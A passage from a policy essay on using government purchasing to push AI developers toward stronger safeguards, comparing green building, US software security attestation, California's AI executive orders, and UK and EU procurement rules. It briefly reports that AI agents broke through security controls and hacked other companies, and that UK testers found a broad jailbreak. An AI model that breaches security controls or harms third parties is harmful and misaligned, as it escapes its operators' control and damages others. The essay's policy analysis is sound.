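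Governments are also much bigger customers for construction than for AI. Simcoe and Toffel cite an estimate that federal, state and local governments together paid for 26% of US maintenance and repair construction. They warn against applying their results to markets where the government's share is small or where private adopters gain little. General regulation followed here too, when a statewide green building policy took effect in August 2009, eight months after the study period ended.

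The biggest difference between green building and AI safety is how much the buyer gains. Studies found that LEED buildings earned 3 to 5% more rent, while the extra design and paperwork cost around $30,000 for a typical project. A company might also pay more for an AI agent that attackers can't trick into leaking its files. But it has no such reason to pay for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

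The coordination result may apply better to independent testing than to safeguards. Few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, partly because few customers pay for such testing. If agencies bought only models that an accredited outside tester had examined, more testers would have a reason to hire specialists, and banks and hospitals could then use the same testers.

A pass mark can also lower safety. Simcoe and Toffel point out that a sharp cutoff can lead suppliers to cluster just above it, including some that would otherwise have done better. Suppose an agency accepts models that help with no more than 1% of dangerous requests. If other customers prefer looser safeguards, a developer whose model helps with 0.2% might let that rise to 0.9%, which would still pass.

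### The software security form

The software case involves products and companies much more like those in AI. In May 2021, after Russian spies hid malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds, President Biden ordered agencies to demand more secure software. An OMB memo in September 2022 required producers to state that they followed secure development practices, and the White House approved a standard form for this in March 2024, 34 months after the order, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

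OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026, after only 22 months. It argued that the requirement had kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and had ignored insecure hardware. OMB's director, Russell Vought, called the process "unproven and burdensome". Agencies may still use the form, as Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) explains, and they can decide whether to ask for a list of a product's software components. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes the change as a move from one common rule to requirements that each agency tailors.

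A supplier may now face several different requests, which gives it less reason to change its whole product line than a single form did. Vought was right that a signature doesn't prove good security, but even a weak form can be useful as a common minimum.

The rule probably had little effect on the best software companies. Steve Lipner, who heads the industry group SAFECode, wrote that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the underlying standards anyway. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner said his group hadn't found the form especially burdensome and had mainly objected that it covered only some of the recommended practices. SAFECode represents companies that already take security seriously, so his account is weaker evidence about careless companies, whose behaviour the rule had more room to change.

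The US government is a larger customer for software than it was for cars, but it probably still buys well under a tenth of the software sold worldwide. It spends somewhat more than $100 billion a year on all information technology, much of it to keep old systems running, while global software sales total about $1 trillion.

No general US law on software security followed. The Biden administration had planned to write the form into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which would have made it harder to remove, but the Trump administration dropped that plan before January, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). In 2024, the European Union passed the Cyber Resilience Act, a security law for digital products that doesn't depend on government purchases.

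The form covered how a company develops its software, an approach worth copying for AI. A company that secures its engineers' computers normally does so for every product built on them. An agency that wants its conditions to protect other customers too should likewise ask about the developer's practices, such as how it guards model weights or who can change a safeguard. But such a condition regulates more of the company's internal operations than a filter requirement does, so it is easier to challenge in court.

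### California tries purchasing, then regulation

California has made the most explicit attempt to use state purchases to influence AI companies. Its *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), signed by Governor Gavin Newsom on 30 March, describes procurement as "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior". The order gives two state departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that want state business. These would let companies attest to and explain their safeguards against harms including child sexual abuse material, harmful bias, and violations of civil rights such as unlawful surveillance.

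Newsom's list doesn't include biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model, though it allows for more subjects. The order also calls for companies to describe their safeguards but sets no minimum standard for them. A frontier developer could probably comply by submitting documents it already publishes.

California's order applies to vendors nationwide, but it lacks the force of law and doesn't tell agencies to re-examine existing contracts, according to Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026). Baker Botts' *California Publishes Executive Order on AI* notes that the agencies' follow-up actions could still bind companies. Lawyers writing in The Government Contractor (2026) expected the state's standard terms to have broad effects on companies' AI policies, nationally or even globally. That is plausible for policy documents, since a company would rather write one than a separate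 version for each state, but less plausible for an expensive safeguard that a company could switch on for state accounts only.

Newsom also used the order to weaken the federal government's leverage. The state's chief information security officer must review any new federal designation of a company as a supply chain risk. If the officer finds it improper, state departments get guidance on how to keep buying from that company. The order came 27 days after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. State purchases can't replace a lost Pentagon contract, but they may reassure private customers, and losing those customers would have cost Anthropic far more than losing the contract.

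On 28 June, a month before the certifications were due, Newsom announced a deal that gave state agencies and local governments Claude at half price. *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (Constantin, 2026) lists free training and technical support among the other benefits. The state could also have bargained for a new safeguard, but there is no report that it did. It may have seen no need, because Newsom and Anthropic already agreed on much of AI policy.

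By autumn Newsom was relying on regulation. After reports that AI agents had broken through security controls and hacked other companies, he signed laws on independent verification and AI auditors. On 18 September he followed them with State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which asked officials to study a "kill switch" for frontier models and independent verifiers stationed inside every large frontier developer. The order describes the state's earlier work on AI purchasing but doesn't mention any new certification.

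Two months later, officials recommended mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown. They also wanted the state to be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These measures don't depend on what the state buys. California has power over developers mainly because so many are based there, including, by Newsom's count, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies.

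Other advice to states has narrower aims. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) treats procurement as the first line of defence for responsible AI in the public sector. A state can do a lot there without changing what the developer sells to anyone else, for example by refusing to buy a system that wrongly denies people benefits.

### Britain and the European Union

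Britain has a formal power to exclude suppliers, but takes a friendly approach to frontier developers. Under the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, ministers can put a company on a central debarment list after an investigation. Public buyers must exclude a company listed on a mandatory ground, and may exclude one listed on a discretionary ground. The grounds include serious crimes, professional misconduct, poor performance and threats to national security. Releasing a dangerous model to the public isn't a ground in itself, so ministers would have to show that it falls under an existing one.

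The government has also signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, covering topics such as the use of AI in public services and cooperation on security research. These may help officials get meetings and early information, but they are voluntary. They impose no legal duty to add a safeguard or delay a model, and a developer that ignored one would face no penalty under it.

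Britain has nevertheless used testing to get developers to improve their safeguards. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both described fixing weaknesses that the UK AI Security Institute had found. Anthropic restructured part of its safeguards after the institute's testers found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request. These changes helped users far beyond the British government. The institute offered expert testers and early warning of attacks, which a developer might want even if Britain bought no licences.

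In the European Union, public buyers must exclude companies convicted of crimes such as fraud and corruption, normally for up to five years. They may exclude a company for up to three years over grave professional misconduct or serious failures under an earlier public contract. A company can regain eligibility by showing that it has reformed, much as in the United States. But for most purchases each buyer makes its own decision, so if a German ministry excluded a developer, that wouldn't automatically stop a Spanish city from hiring it.

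The EU also offers model AI contract clauses, which any public buyer can attach to a purchase. They grew out of terms that Amsterdam drew up in 2018. The 2025 edition has a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Suppliers accept duties in areas such as risk management, record keeping and human oversight. The clauses suit a city buying software to detect benefit fraud, but they do less to control a frontier developer when the city's supplier has built its software on that developer's model.

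EU regulation covers that gap more directly. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whoever their customers are. But the Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Constantin points out that a European developer refusing a military use would have to rely on its contract.

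### Joining other buyers or copying their terms

A small buyer can gain leverage by acting with others. Suppose ten governments each spend $20 million a year with a developer, and each has a 90% chance of carrying out a threat to stop. One government's threat alone means an expected loss of $18 million for the developer. If all ten make the threat together and the boycott collapses when any one drops out, it has only about a 35% chance of holding (0.9^10), but the expected loss is still about $70 million, nearly four times as much. That might be enough to get better logs or an extra round of tests, but not a month's delay to a flagship model.

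Governments have mostly joined together to get lower prices. Local governments in California, for example, can use the state's half-price Claude deal (Nitzberg, 2026, *Newsom's office touts Anthropic 'partnership,' 50% discount on Claude AI*). Every buyer wants a discount, but one may want fewer refusals and another stronger safeguards, so a coalition that tries to satisfy them all may end up asking for very little.

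In 2018 a review for the Dutch justice ministry found that Microsoft Office was collecting data about how civil servants used it, in breach of European privacy law. The ministry negotiated with Microsoft on behalf of the central government, which had about 300,000 workstations. Microsoft changed its software and contract terms, and in November 2019 it announced that it would offer terms based on the Dutch ones to business customers worldwide.

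In this case, a modest public buyer did obtain a mitigation that spread, although the case concerned privacy and ordinary office software. The ministry had one strong advantage, which was that the privacy law also applied to Microsoft's other European customers. Those customers wanted the same protection, so B was high, and separate terms for one country would have been inconvenient. There is no known case of a smaller government getting a frontier developer to add a comparable safeguard just by threatening to buy elsewhere.

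Copying terms requires less coordination than a boycott. The GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José started in 2023, shares a standard vendor agreement and fact sheet among hundreds of US public agencies. A supplier that has filled in the fact sheet for one city can reuse most of it for the next. A small city could also copy a federal term that requires notice whenever a model's guardrails become weaker, and the developer could send it the notice it already had to write for GSA.
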